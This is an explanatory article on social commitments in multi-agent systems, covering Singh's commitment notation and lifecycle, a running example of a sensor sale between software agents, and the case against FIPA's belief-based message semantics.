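# Social commitments and accountability in multi-agent systems

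## What is a social commitment between agents?

In a multi-agent system, where several programs, sometimes together with people, interact, a social commitment is one agent's publicly recognised obligation to another to bring about a certain condition if some other condition comes to hold. For example, a program that offers, on a company's behalf, to deliver goods once the customer pays has made a commitment to the customer. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, and Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, developed the notion in the 1990s. Researchers have since used it to define what messages between agents mean, an approach they call social semantics. In this approach, the meaning of a message is what it changes between the parties. An offer creates a new conditional commitment for the sender, and anyone who has the messages and knows the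 shared rules can work out what each agent has committed to do and for whom.

### Agents and their messages

In *Commitments for Business Processes*, Singh defines an agent as an active computational entity with a persistent identity that perceives its environment, reasons about it, starts activities in it and communicates with other agents. A purchasing program that compares prices and places orders fits this definition. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

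A multi-agent system is open when its agents come from different parties and serve different interests, as in an online market where each trader brings its own software. Singh concludes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such agents are autonomous, because their users are independent and few rules constrain what the agents do, and heterogeneous, because their designers are independent and may build them in any way they like. Whoever sets up such a market can specify what passes between the agents but cannot control how they work internally.

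Communication suits these conditions because it leaves the receiver a choice. An agent that receives a request can refuse it or stay silent, if it is willing to accept the consequences, whereas it has no choice when another agent locks a file it needs. Each message has a sender, a receiver, a content and a type. The content is a proposition, such as "the window is open". The type specifies what the sender is doing with that proposition, such as asserting it or asking the receiver to make it true.

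Message types come from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language associated with J. L. Austin and John Searle, which treats saying something as a way of doing something. For example, a person can make a promise by saying "I promise to come." The theory distinguishes the words (the locution), the act performed in saying them (the illocution) and the effect on the hearer (the perlocution). A guest who wants some air may ask the host to open a window or may only remark on the heat. The locutions differ, but the illocution is the same request, and the perlocution is the host's response, such as getting up to open the window.

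Philosophers sort speech acts into classes, several of which bear on commitments between agents. According to Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), promises and other commissives ordinarily commit the speaker to the hearer. Assertives commit the speaker to the truth of a statement. Directives, such as orders, presuppose that the hearer already has a commitment to do as told, so an order can create a new commitment for a worker if it comes from a foreman but not if it comes from a passer-by. The older agent communication languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, include such types in the message format, with labels like *inform*, *request* and *propose*, so that the receiver can tell which act a message performs. Agents built on language models mostly talk in free text without such labels. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of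 such agents playing the game Among Us, therefore had to assign the speech-act classes to the dialogue.

Some acts take effect regardless of what the actor intended. Raising a hand at an auction makes a bid even if the bidder meant to wave to a friend, and pressing "submit" on a shopping page authorises a charge to the card. Singh uses both examples to argue that a message's meaning depends on the institution in which it is sent, and the theory of social commitments starts from this idea.

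### The four parts of a commitment

The standard notation for a commitment is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. In "If you pay, I will deliver the goods", the speaker is the debtor, the hearer is the creditor, payment is the antecedent and delivery is the consequent. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, treats this conditional form as basic, so an unconditional commitment is the special case in which the antecedent is "true".

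A commitment is detached when its antecedent becomes true, which makes the commitment unconditional. It is discharged when the debtor brings about the consequent. If the debtor does not discharge a detached commitment in time, the commitment is violated.

The vocabulary of debt misleads some newcomers. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh's retrospective on some twenty years of work, corrects the most common misreadings. Any condition can serve as the consequent of a commitment, not just a payment of money. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor although the customer gets the parcel. A constable's commitment to a district attorney to arrest someone has the same form, and nobody would call the arrested person a beneficiary. "Public" also has a weaker sense than in everyday use.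 A commitment is public because it exists between agents and not inside one of them, so it still counts as public if the two agents keep it secret from everyone else. An outside observer can track it only after seeing the messages.

In addition to its four parts, a commitment has a context, which is the organisation or community within which the debtor makes the commitment and whose rules apply to it. The context of a sale on eBay is eBay, which may penalise a seller who does not ship. The 1999 paper includes the context in the formula C(x, y, G, p), where G is the group and p is the condition that the debtor x owes the creditor y. *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations* (Torroni, Chesani and colleagues, 2009) uses two formulas, C(x, y, p) for an unconditional commitment and CC(x, y, p, q) for a conditional one. These differences are mostly in notation, and the four-part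 form can express the same commitments with the context left implicit.

Singh distinguishes practical commitments, which concern what the debtor will do, from dialectical commitments, which concern what the debtor claims is true. A stock quote can be a dialectical commitment to a claim about the price, which others may challenge, or a practical commitment to sell at that price. Sales and deliveries depend on practical commitments.

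### Private plans and public debts

Artificial intelligence had a notion of commitment before this one, and it meant something else. In the planning research of the 1970s, a commitment was an agent's attachment to its own course of action, and designers tried to keep such commitments few so that a plan left as many options open as possible. When researchers turned to groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to build commitments between agents out of the same private material, by adding mutual beliefs and joint intentions. (Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.)

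In *Social and psychological commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1991) distinguished internal, or psychological, commitment (P-commitment) from external, or social, commitment (S-commitment). He argued that the two are related but that theorists must not conflate them. Castelfranchi (1995) made social commitment central to understanding groups and organisations. Singh (1999) gave a definition that includes the context group, an idea present in his account from the start, and listed the operations by which agents can change a commitment after making it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises by agents built on language models, recounts the same shift from commitment as persistence in one's own intentions to commitment as a relation between agents.

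An agent can have a social commitment without having the corresponding goal. In Singh's example, an airline sells 120 tickets for an aircraft with 100 seats. It has a social commitment to each of the 120 passengers, yet it cannot have the goal of seating them all. It may sincerely expect that at least 20 will miss the flight, and if fewer do, it pays compensation and still comes out ahead on average. The reverse case is even more common, since agents have many goals that they never promise anyone to pursue. A commitment also does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If Bianca offers Alessia a camera only to keep her from buying someone else's, and Alessia knows it is a trick, the offer still binds Bianca, and Alessia can complain if Bianca does not honour it.

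A social commitment resembles an obligation owed to a particular party, as Singh acknowledges, but the two differ mainly in origin. A designer or legislator can impose an obligation from outside, whereas an agent becomes the debtor of a commitment through something it communicates now or communicated earlier. An observer should therefore be able to trace each commitment to the debtor's own messages.

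Singh and Castelfranchi disagree about whether a debtor can create a commitment alone. Castelfranchi requires the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists. Otherwise, he worries, an agent could "commit" itself to harming another, and a threat would count as a commitment to its victim. Singh holds that a commitment exists as soon as the debtor declares it under the appropriate conventions. For example, a customer may hear an offer, say nothing for a week, and then pay, and the offer is binding throughout. He adds that a theory with compulsory acceptance must still explain the time between the offer and the reply, when the creditor can already bind the debtor by accepting. This argument seems decisive for offers. His answer to the worry about threats is less satisfying. He says the victim can ignore the commitment or release the debtor from it, but until then the threat is still recorded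 as something owed to the victim. Singh grants in the 2008 paper that requiring acceptance is reasonable in some applications, and his notation can express that requirement.

### The sale of ten sensors

Suppose that a seller S and a buyer B are software agents run by two companies that trade in the same online market. On day 1, S sends B an offer: ten sensors for $500 if B pays by day 5, with delivery within three days of payment. The rules of the market make an offer a commitment of its sender, and so the message creates

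C(S, B, paid, delivered)

where *paid* means that B pays S $500 by the end of day 5, and *delivered* means that the ten sensors reach B no later than three days after the payment.

Time limits determine when a commitment expires and when it is violated. Singh (2019), in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, gives a commitment similar to the sensor sale. The customer has ten days from the quote to order and pay at least 90 per cent of the quoted amount, and the merchant then has five days to ship. If the customer misses the first deadline, the commitment expires and nobody is at fault, but a merchant who misses the second has violated it. In the sensor sale, a payment on day 4 obliges S to deliver by day 7, while a payment on day 6 obliges S to nothing under this offer. S may also make the same offer to other buyers, or to B again next month, and each offer creates a separate commitment.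 *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a specification language that handles deadlines and distinguishes between such instances.

The commitment binds only S, so the offer does not oblige B to buy. The theory sets no order between antecedent and consequent, so if S sends the sensors on day 2, before any money arrives, S discharges its commitment early but gains no claim on B from it. To hold B to payment, S needs a second commitment, C(B, S, delivered, paid), with B as debtor and its own time limits. According to Singh, such matching pairs are common in business protocols, but B has to make the second commitment.

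An observer who knows the market's rules can tell from the offer alone that S is the debtor and B the creditor, what would make the debt due, by when, and what would then count as default. Someone who read S's message without knowing which convention applied could not tell whether S owed anything. For example, a broker's stock quote to a trader by convention only reports the last known price, whereas a merchant's quote to a customer can count as an offer to sell, and may stay open for a month or for a minute depending on the trade.

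The same observer could not tell from the offer whether B wants the sensors or will ever pay. Nor could the observer tell whether S has ten sensors in stock, intends to send them, or has promised the same ten to another buyer in the hope that one of the two will drop out. The offer also does not specify which ten sensors S will send or how S will pack them. Singh would deliberately leave these details out of the commitment because they belong to the seller's internal policy and a buyer could not check them. The offer alone does not show a breach, since nothing is due yet.

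Later messages can show a violation. If they record B's payment on day 4 and no sensors have reached B by the end of day 7, S has violated its commitment, whatever S believed or intended. Singh gives the example of a friend who promises a lift to the airport and does not turn up. The friend has broken his promise whether he forgot or had to deal with an emergency, and the traveller can tell that he broke it without knowing the reason.

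A commitment is a kind of norm, which is a public standard for conduct between agents. Other norms include prohibitions, authorizations and powers. Accountability is a relation in which one party must answer to another for its conduct, and the other may judge the answer and act on that judgment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys accountability across several disciplines. In a sensor sale, a log can establish that seller S owed buyer B a delivery and did not make it. Can public commitments like this, identified from messages, make agents accountable when nobody can inspect their minds?

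## Why not define messages by what the sender believes and intends?

The best-known early languages for software agents define a message by what its sender must believe and intend, and what the receiver should believe or do as a result. This approach, called mentalistic semantics, comes from research on human conversation, where a listener often has to infer what a speaker means. Singh and others proposed replacing it with commitments, mainly because nobody outside an agent can check what the agent believes.

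### KQML and the FIPA language

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, grew out of a research project, the Knowledge Sharing Effort. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) describes KQML as the first attempt at a practical agent language built on speech acts. An agent sends a *tell* message to change the receiver's beliefs and an *achieve* message to change the receiver's goals.

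In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin defined a formal semantics for KQML based on the mental states of both agents. Before the seller S can tell the buyer B that it has ten sensors in stock, S must believe it, S must know that B wants to learn of this belief, and B must intend to learn of it. S therefore cannot tell B something that B has not asked for. After the message, B knows that S believes it has the sensors, and S knows that B knows this.

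The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, based its standard agent language on ARCOL, a language from France Télécom. An early proposal, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, had offered ARCOL to FIPA. The *FIPA Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 message types, including *inform*, *request* and *subscribe*. A developer may leave out almost any of these types, but an agent that uses one must use it as the standard defines it.

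### The conditions on "inform"

FIPA gives each message type a feasibility precondition (FP), which must hold before an agent can send the message, and a rational effect (RE), which is the result the sender aims for. When agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, they are:

FP: Bᵢ φ ∧ ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ)

RE: Bⱼ φ

Bᵢ φ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼ φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, while Uifⱼ φ means that j is unsure but leans one way or the other. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, but it does not have to find out what the receiver thinks.

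The message's intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ. FIPA does not guarantee this effect, since the receiver may distrust the sender. According to the standard, the receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too.

Two other types cover some cases that *inform* leaves out. An agent uses *confirm* if it believes that the receiver is unsure about φ, and *disconfirm* if it believes that φ is false and that the receiver believes φ or leans towards it. But at the end of a negotiation, B may want to write "So the price is $500" to put the agreement on record. B believes that S already accepts this, so under FIPA's definitions B can neither inform S of it nor confirm it. People in business often repeat agreed terms because this makes them easier to prove later.

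Even the FIPA messages closest to a promise report the sender's state of mind. An agent that sends *agree* informs the receiver that it intends to perform an action once a stated condition holds. An agent that sends *propose* informs the receiver that, once the receiver wants it to act and the condition holds, it will adopt the intention to do so.

Suppose that S had sent its offer of ten sensors as a FIPA *propose*. In FIPA's logic, an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. On day 1, S might sincerely intend to deliver, then take B's money on day 4 and conclude that it cannot get the sensors. S would have complied with the definition of *propose* throughout, although B has paid and received nothing. If S was bluffing when it sent the offer, it violated the definition on day 1, even if it later changed its mind and delivered on time.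 Both results are reversed if S is judged by its commitments, because the sincere seller violated its commitment and the bluffer discharged its own.

FIPA's prose comes closer to the social approach in one place, its description of *request-when*, a message in which one agent asks another to act as soon as some condition becomes true. FIPA writes that a receiver that does not refuse takes on a "commitment", which lasts until the condition comes true, the requester cancels or the receiver sends a refusal. The formula for the message includes only the requester's intention.

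### What an outsider would have to check

Suppose S informs B that it has ten sensors in stock, and B later learns that the shelves were empty. This does not prove that S violated FIPA's precondition, which concerns what S believed, because S may have relied on an out-of-date inventory. A true statement does not prove compliance either, because S may have believed it to be false. To check compliance, B would have to inspect S's internal state, but S belongs to another company.

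A program's code might not show what the program believes or intends. FIPA lets developers store an intention as an explicit data structure or leave it implicit in the workings of a simple Java program, and it gives no rule for identifying the intention from the code. A tester could count only beliefs that appear in a list labelled "beliefs", but most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists can act on them quite differently. If the tester instead accepts each developer's explanation of what the program believes, every program passes.

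FIPA admits that it has not solved conformance testing and leaves it for later work. It also places insincere agents outside the scope of the standard, which is a serious omission for a language that competing traders might use. In practice, developers could build agents that exchange FIPA messages without dealing with the semantics. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a platform for building such agents, did not explicitly take the semantics into account, and it presents the add-on as a remedy.

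Singh argued against mentalistic semantics in 1998 and summarised the argument soon afterwards in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. His philosophical objection is that communication is public and beliefs are private, so a semantics based only on beliefs misses what happens when agents exchange messages without having the "right" beliefs, as when someone bids at an auction by accident. His practical objection is that engineers need to ensure that only acceptable interactions occur, and they cannot verify an agent's beliefs and intentions without access to its internal construction. Singh adds that even an engineer who knew every detail of that construction could not use existing theories to identify a unique set of beliefs.

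He then proposes four criteria for the semantics of an agent language:

- It should be formal, so that independent developers have an exact specification to work from.
- It should be declarative, which means that it describes what a message means and leaves open how an agent processes it.
- It should be verifiable, so that someone can determine whether an agent is acting in accordance with it.
- It should be meaningful, which means that it rests on an intuitive understanding of communication and does not treat messages as arbitrary tokens.

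Singh uses the criteria to eliminate the existing candidates. Descriptions in plain English are not formal. Finite-state machines, which specify the allowed order of messages, are neither declarative nor meaningful, since a machine that allows "accept" after "offer" would work equally well if its labels were nonsense words. Temporal logic, a logic of what holds at different times, is also not meaningful if a designer applies it directly to the labels. Mentalistic semantics is not verifiable. Singh concludes that commitments expressed in temporal logic meet all four criteria.

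The list comes from an advocate of commitments, and whether a semantics is "meaningful" is partly a matter of taste. But the criterion of verifiability alone is enough for the case against mentalistic semantics, and FIPA's own admission supports the case on that criterion. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) reports a consensus among nine researchers that any semantics for open systems must rest on social concepts and that FIPA's is unsuitable for such systems. Several of the nine had developed commitment-based approaches. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, recall that FIPA asked for alternatives in about 2001 or 2002, received at least two, and kept its intention-based model anyway.

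### When can anyone verify a semantics?

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge made the complaint about FIPA precise in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), which treats the precondition of a message as a specification for the program that sends it. If *inform* requires the sender to believe φ, an agent conforms when its program meets that requirement every time it sends the message. Testing conformance then becomes ordinary program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. But FIPA's specification refers to beliefs and intentions. Wooldridge points out that nobody understood how to attribute such states to programs in general, so a verifier would have no way to check a program against the specification.

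In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. According to an online collection of notes on agent communication, his earlier paper, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), shows that FIPA's semantics is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. The notes also describe two simpler frameworks he constructed, in which verification is possible but co-NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is always fast. A simpler logic would remove the undecidability, but a verifier would still need a way to find out what a program believes.

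In the 1999 paper, Wooldridge remedies this by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the values in its memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system in which the program's local state is the same as it is now.

For example, suppose S's program reports ten sensors in stock only when its inventory count is ten or more. If the count always matches the shelves, S knows that its report is true, and the program conforms to the semantics. If the count can lag behind the shelves, S does not know this, and the program does not conform even when the report happens to be true.

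To prove such properties, a verifier translates the programs of all the agents into one formula of temporal logic and derives the specification from it. However, the verifier needs the code of every agent, and the sender of a message must stop and wait until the receiver takes it. The standard is also stricter than sincerity, because a program cannot know something false, so an honest mistake counts as a breach. Wooldridge offers his language, which has only four message types, as a proof of concept.

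Other researchers made belief precise, but only for particular kinds of agent. Vieira and colleagues define how an incoming message changes an agent's mental state in AgentSpeak, a programming language that gives each agent an explicit store of beliefs. They acknowledge that their results formally hold only for AgentSpeak agents. An old program wrapped in an agent so that it can send FIPA messages still has no well-defined beliefs. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) apply model checking, an automatic method for verifying finite-state systems, to agents written in a variant of MABLE, another language based on beliefs, desires and intentions.

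These methods can help anyone who has the agent's code, such as a company testing its own agent before release. But B could not use them on S unless S handed over its program and B could be sure that S was running it.

### Why mutual belief is not a substitute

Some theorists tried to define commitments between agents in terms of mutual beliefs, so that S is committed to B if the two mutually believe that S will deliver. Singh raises three objections to this idea in *Commitments in multiagent systems*.

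The account gives the wrong answer when one party is suspicious. In the case of Bianca's camera, Alessia sees through the trick, so the two have no mutual belief, and Alessia would therefore have no grounds for complaint. Sellers could then escape every commitment by being obviously dishonest.

Mutual belief is also fragile, because it has infinitely many levels and must hold at every one. Singh imagines that Alessia begins to doubt, at the hundredth level, whether Bianca still believes that Alessia expects the camera. This doubt ends the mutual belief, but Bianca still owes the camera.

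The third objection concerns asynchronous communication, in which a message may take any length of time to arrive. When S sends its offer, it does not know whether B has received it. B can acknowledge the offer, but then B does not know whether the acknowledgment has arrived. S can acknowledge the acknowledgment, and so on, but each message adds only one level of belief, and its sender still does not know whether it has arrived. Results in distributed computing show that agents in such a system can mutually believe only propositions that were true from the start, so an offer cannot create a new mutual belief.

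According to Singh, artificial intelligence researchers avoided the problem by assuming that a single message creates mutual belief, as though all the agents kept their beliefs in one central store. He argues that this assumption amounts to a convention about what the message does, and that modeling the resulting commitment directly would be more honest.

This last objection does not apply to the effect of FIPA's *inform*, which requires only that the receiver believe the content. A theorist could also require only two or three levels of shared belief, which messages can create, but the camera case would still be an objection. Commitments do not remove the effects of delay either. While a message is in transit, S and B may disagree about what S owes, although the commitment does not depend on their agreement.

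### What beliefs and intentions are good for

Defining messages by mental states can help an agent decide which message to send. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to have a barbecue, so he needs to know whether it is raining. A planning program in Harry's position can look for a message whose rational effect serves this goal, and so choose to ask Sally about the weather rather than whether she has bought shares. The precondition of a question also stops Harry from asking about something he already knows. The *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* claims that this kind of design allows flexible conversations and lets developers add a new service without specifying how it relates to all the others.

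Defining messages by beliefs and intentions works best when agents cooperate or when one team designs them all. Singh accepts that beliefs and intentions may be useful for designing an agent's internals, but he objects to requiring them of agents that other people build. He also grants that inferring intentions can be essential in human communication, where an observer may need to decide whether a raised arm is a signal or just exercise. The type labels in agent languages avoid this problem, but agents that write free text do not supply them, so Singh's reply is weaker for those agents.

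In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, by Chopra and colleagues, Frank Dignum objects that commitments only shift the problem. Anyone can determine which commitments a message creates, but this does not settle how the agents will behave, because the relation between commitments and behaviour is not well defined. He suggests that an institution could connect the two by regulating agents according to their commitments. Dignum is right that a commitment alone does not predict what its debtor will do, but B can still recognise a late delivery, whereas it cannot observe S's intentions.

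### Can beliefs be made public?

A middle position keeps the vocabulary of belief but makes the beliefs public. Gaudou, Herzig, Longin and Nickles developed a semantics of this kind based on social attitudes, and Boella and colleagues developed one based on the roles that agents play. Singh's own semantics contains a related idea. An agent that informs another of p commits itself to the truth of p and also to its own sincerity. For a statement from S to B, the second commitment is

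C(S, B, true, S believes p)

The message shows that this commitment exists, so B can challenge S's sincerity as well as the facts. Finding out whether S has kept the commitment is much harder. Singh concedes that B may only be able to detect insincerity indirectly, for example if S makes contradictory statements at about the same time, and that agents in open environments cannot safely determine whether others are sincere.

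Public beliefs do not meet the objection if "belief" refers to S's actual state of mind, because an outsider still cannot check it. A market could instead rule that S counts as believing p if S has said p and has not withdrawn it. It could also apply the rule to a role, so that any agent trading as a merchant counts as believing its own stock reports, whatever program it runs.

Suppose S tells B that it has ten sensors and then tells another buyer that it has had none all week. An observer with both messages can establish that S has publicly taken incompatible positions, without knowing which one S believed, if either. This version of the hybrid is verifiable, and it could let agents keep using FIPA's message types. But a "belief" of this kind is hardly different from a dialectical commitment, since it is a public claim that others can hold S to, and it reveals no more about S's mind than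 the messages do.

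## How do messages create, change and end commitments?

A commitment has a small number of possible states. It changes state when one of the parties sends a message or when another event they can observe occurs, such as a delivery or a deadline passing. The table shows how the seller's offer of ten sensors, C(S, B, paid, delivered), can lead to each possible outcome.

| State | How the commitment reaches it | In the sensor sale |
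|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor creates the commitment | S sends the offer on day 1 |
| Detached | The antecedent comes to hold | B pays on day 4 |
| Discharged | The consequent comes to hold | The sensors reach B by day 7 |
| Violated | The deadline for the consequent passes after the commitment has become detached | Day 7 ends and B has no sensors |
| Expired | The deadline for the antecedent passes | Day 5 ends and B has not paid |
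| Cancelled | The debtor revokes the commitment | S withdraws the offer on day 2 |
| Released | The creditor or the context frees the debtor | B tells S on day 5 that it no longer wants the sensors |

A conditional commitment can move to any other state except violated, because S owes nothing until B pays. A detached commitment can no longer expire, but S can still discharge, violate or cancel it, and B can still release S. The other five states are final.

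Cancellation is awkward because its effect on B depends on when S cancels. If S withdraws the offer on day 2, B loses only the chance to buy, but by day 5 B has already paid for sensors that will not come. Singh therefore ignores the difference between cancelling and violating when he defines compliance. An agent complies with a protocol if it discharges every commitment of its own that becomes detached, so a seller that has been paid and doesn't deliver fails to comply even if it announces that it is cancelling.

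An observer also needs a deadline to establish that a commitment has been violated. In an example without one, Singh counts a buyer's detached commitment to pay as violated if the buyer never pays. The buyer could always pay later, so an observer could only report that the payment is still outstanding.

### The six operations

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on commitments, and Torroni and colleagues repeat the list with some changes to who may perform them.

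| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | In the sensor sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor | S sends the offer |
| Discharge | Fulfils the commitment | The debtor, by bringing about the consequent | S gets the sensors to B on day 6 |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the rules of the context | S withdraws the offer |
| Release | Frees the debtor | The creditor or the context | B lets S off, or the market does |
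| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The debtor, or else the new debtor or the context (accounts differ) | A wholesaler, W, takes over the delivery |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor or the context | B transfers its claim to a customer, D |

Agents can usually perform five of these operations just by sending the right message. Discharge is the exception, since S cannot deliver sensors by writing that it has delivered them. An agent can discharge a commitment with a message only if the commitment was to send one, such as a receipt.

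The two accounts differ on who can delegate a commitment. Torroni and colleagues let the debtor delegate, so S could name W as the new debtor. Taken literally, this would bind W to a delivery it never agreed to make, although they add that delegation may require an agreement between the agents. Singh's 1999 list avoids this problem by having the new debtor or the context delegate. Either W itself takes over the commitment, or the market transfers it under rules W accepted when it joined. Neither list requires B's consent, though B may care a great deal about who delivers. In both versions W replaces S as debtor, but whether S must still answer for W's failure is a separate question.

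Assignment changes a commitment's creditor but not its consequent. If B assigns its claim to D, then D becomes the creditor and can release S or complain about a late delivery, but *delivered* still means that the sensors reach B. If D wants the sensors sent to its own address, the parties must change the consequent as well.

Singh regards the rules for revoking a commitment as no less important than the conditions for satisfying it. In an earlier version of his theory, each commitment had its own cancellation clause. A clause set to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and one set to "true" let the debtor cancel it at will. A clause could also link two commitments, so that the debtor could cancel one only by cancelling the other. The 1999 paper moves such conditions into the group's policies, many of which are metacommitments, or commitments about other commitments. For example, a market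 might require sellers to commit to refunding any buyer whose paid order they cancel. Metacommitments can also attach penalties to cancellation.

### What informing, promising and requesting commit an agent to

Singh's semantics for agent languages starts from an idea of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that with each communication a speaker claims that it is true, that it is sincere and that the speaker is justified in making it. Singh turns these three claims into an objective, a subjective and a practical commitment, respectively. "Practical" here refers to the speaker's justification, whereas elsewhere a practical commitment is one to bring something about.

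The table applies his definitions to three messages in the sensor sale. Each entry lists the debtor, the creditor, and what the debtor is committed to.

| Message | Objective | Subjective | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| S informs B that it has ten sensors in stock | S to B: the sensors are in stock | S to B: S believes that they are in stock | S to the market: if S says so, they are in stock |
| S promises B to deliver | S to B: the delivery will happen | S to B: S intends to deliver | S to the market: if S promises delivery, it will happen |
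| B requests that S ship by air | S to B: S will ship by air | S to B: S intends to ship by air | B to the market: if B asks, S will become committed to shipping by air |

The practical commitment has the whole group as its creditor, because a group has an interest in whether its members' messages are reliable. For *inform*, with x as sender, y as receiver and G as the group, Singh writes it as

C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p)

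The arrow is a strict implication, so p must hold whenever x sends this message in any similar situation, not just on this occasion. Suppose S reports ten sensors in stock without looking, and happens to be right. S has met its objective commitment, because the sensors are there, but not its practical one, because it would have sent the same message if the shelves had been empty. The practical commitment demands something close to the knowledge that Wooldridge requires of a sender, but S now owes it to the market as a public commitment.

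A promise works in a similar way. If S promises the same ten sensors to B and another buyer, and the other buyer drops out, S can still deliver to B and meet the objective commitment. But S had no right to be confident that it could deliver, and the practical commitment covers that confidence. B would see nothing wrong in its own messages, but a market operator who saw both promises and knew how many sensors S had could object.

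Requests fit the scheme less well. The formulas for *request* make the receiver the debtor of the objective and subjective commitments, which would let B bind S to ship by air just by asking. Singh contradicts this in his explanation, where he writes that the sender only expects the receiver to commit and that this expectation is not part of the objective meaning. The receiver must explicitly accept the request unless the context already commits it to granting such requests.

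The practical commitment for a request is also too strong for ordinary trade. It commits B to the claim that S will eventually commit to what B asks. If S is free to refuse and does, the claim is false, and B has breached a commitment to the market merely by making the request. The definition suits a customer with a framework contract, or a manager addressing a subordinate. Singh defines *forbid* even more strictly, committing the sender to the claim that the prohibition binds the receiver at once.

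He uses the "conversation for action", a protocol by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, to show how much depends on the organisation. A makes a request, B promises to fulfil it, B later reports that it has done so, and A declares itself satisfied. Either party can also make a counter-offer or withdraw. If B already has a metacommitment to honour A's requests, the request alone creates the commitment that B's promise would have created. The states after the request and after the promise are then the same, so B no longer needs to send the promise.

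### Requests that the receiver must accept

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, give requests a separate state called precommitment. They start from the principle that one agent cannot commit another without a relationship of authority. Asking "Can you bring this book to John?" therefore does not commit the hearer, but it lets the hearer become committed just by saying "Yes, sure".

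Suppose B has paid and asks S on day 5 to ship by air, with a reply due the same day. The request creates a precommitment with S as the prospective debtor. Acceptance by S turns it into an ordinary commitment, and refusal cancels it. B can withdraw the request before S replies, and the precommitment lapses automatically if S misses the deadline for replying. S may also ship by air without replying, and the commitment then counts as fulfilled. Under this last rule, S could get credit for something it was going to do anyway, so Fornara and Colombetti suggest that an agent acting on a request could refer to it explicitly.

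Singh therefore agrees with Fornara and Colombetti that an ordinary request needs the receiver's consent. The advantage of the precommitment is that a record can show a request as unanswered without showing a commitment by the receiver. In a later paper, *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti use their commitment semantics to define a set of basic communicative acts.

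Their model is stricter than Singh's about withdrawing commitments. Only the creditor can cancel a commitment, so their "cancel" corresponds to Singh's "release", and S has no operation for taking back its offer. They also require the period for the condition to come before the period for the content (their name for the consequent). If S sent the sensors on day 2, before B had paid, the delivery would fall outside the period in which it counts. In Singh's account, the same delivery would discharge the commitment early.

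Fornara and Colombetti's rules also move a conditional commitment to "cancelled" when its condition fails. The record would then look the same whether B let an offer lapse or released S from it. A separate state for expired commitments preserves the difference, which could matter if someone later asks why a sale fell through.

### Doing something and standing by a claim

Singh's 2008 paper provides a logic for both practical commitments, such as a commitment to deliver sensors, and dialectical ones, such as a commitment to the truth of a stock report. In this logic, C(r, u) means that a commitment with antecedent r and consequent u is currently active. The formulas omit the debtor and creditor because they are the same throughout. For a practical commitment, the logic represents u by the stretches of time that end with u becoming true.

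Singh offers a menu of postulates, from which a designer can choose the ones that suit an application. Two of them drive the life cycle:

Discharge: u → ¬C(r, u)

Detach: C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u)

According to the discharge postulate, a commitment to bring about u is no longer active once u holds. The detach postulate removes the part of the antecedent that has come true. In Singh's example, a pharmacy commits to delivering medicines if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering if the customer pays. Once the customer also pays, the antecedent is "true" and the commitment is unconditional.

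Under the discharge postulate, u discharges the commitment no matter who brings it about. If *delivered* means only that ten sensors reach B in time, a delivery by W discharges S's commitment. This is convenient if S hired W, but less so if W sent the sensors for its own reasons and S kept B's money. A designer who wants the delivery to come from S must write that into the consequent.

Singh rejects a further postulate that other researchers had built into their systems:

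r → ¬C(r, u)

The rationale for the postulate is that a conditional commitment is no longer needed once its antecedent holds, so a program can delete it. But an unconditional commitment has "true" as its antecedent, which always holds, so the postulate rules out every unconditional commitment, including the one that S has to B after B pays. Singh would keep the original commitment alongside the unconditional one, which implies it. A program can then ignore the original as redundant without contradiction.

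The postulates also exclude some empty or impossible commitments. A commitment that the light will be on if the light is on is empty, because its antecedent already guarantees its consequent. Under the same condition, a debtor also cannot commit to the same creditor to bring about both u and its opposite. This rule applies to each debtor and creditor pair separately, so S can still promise the same ten sensors to two buyers. Both commitments would be active in the logic, which is right because each buyer has a valid claim.

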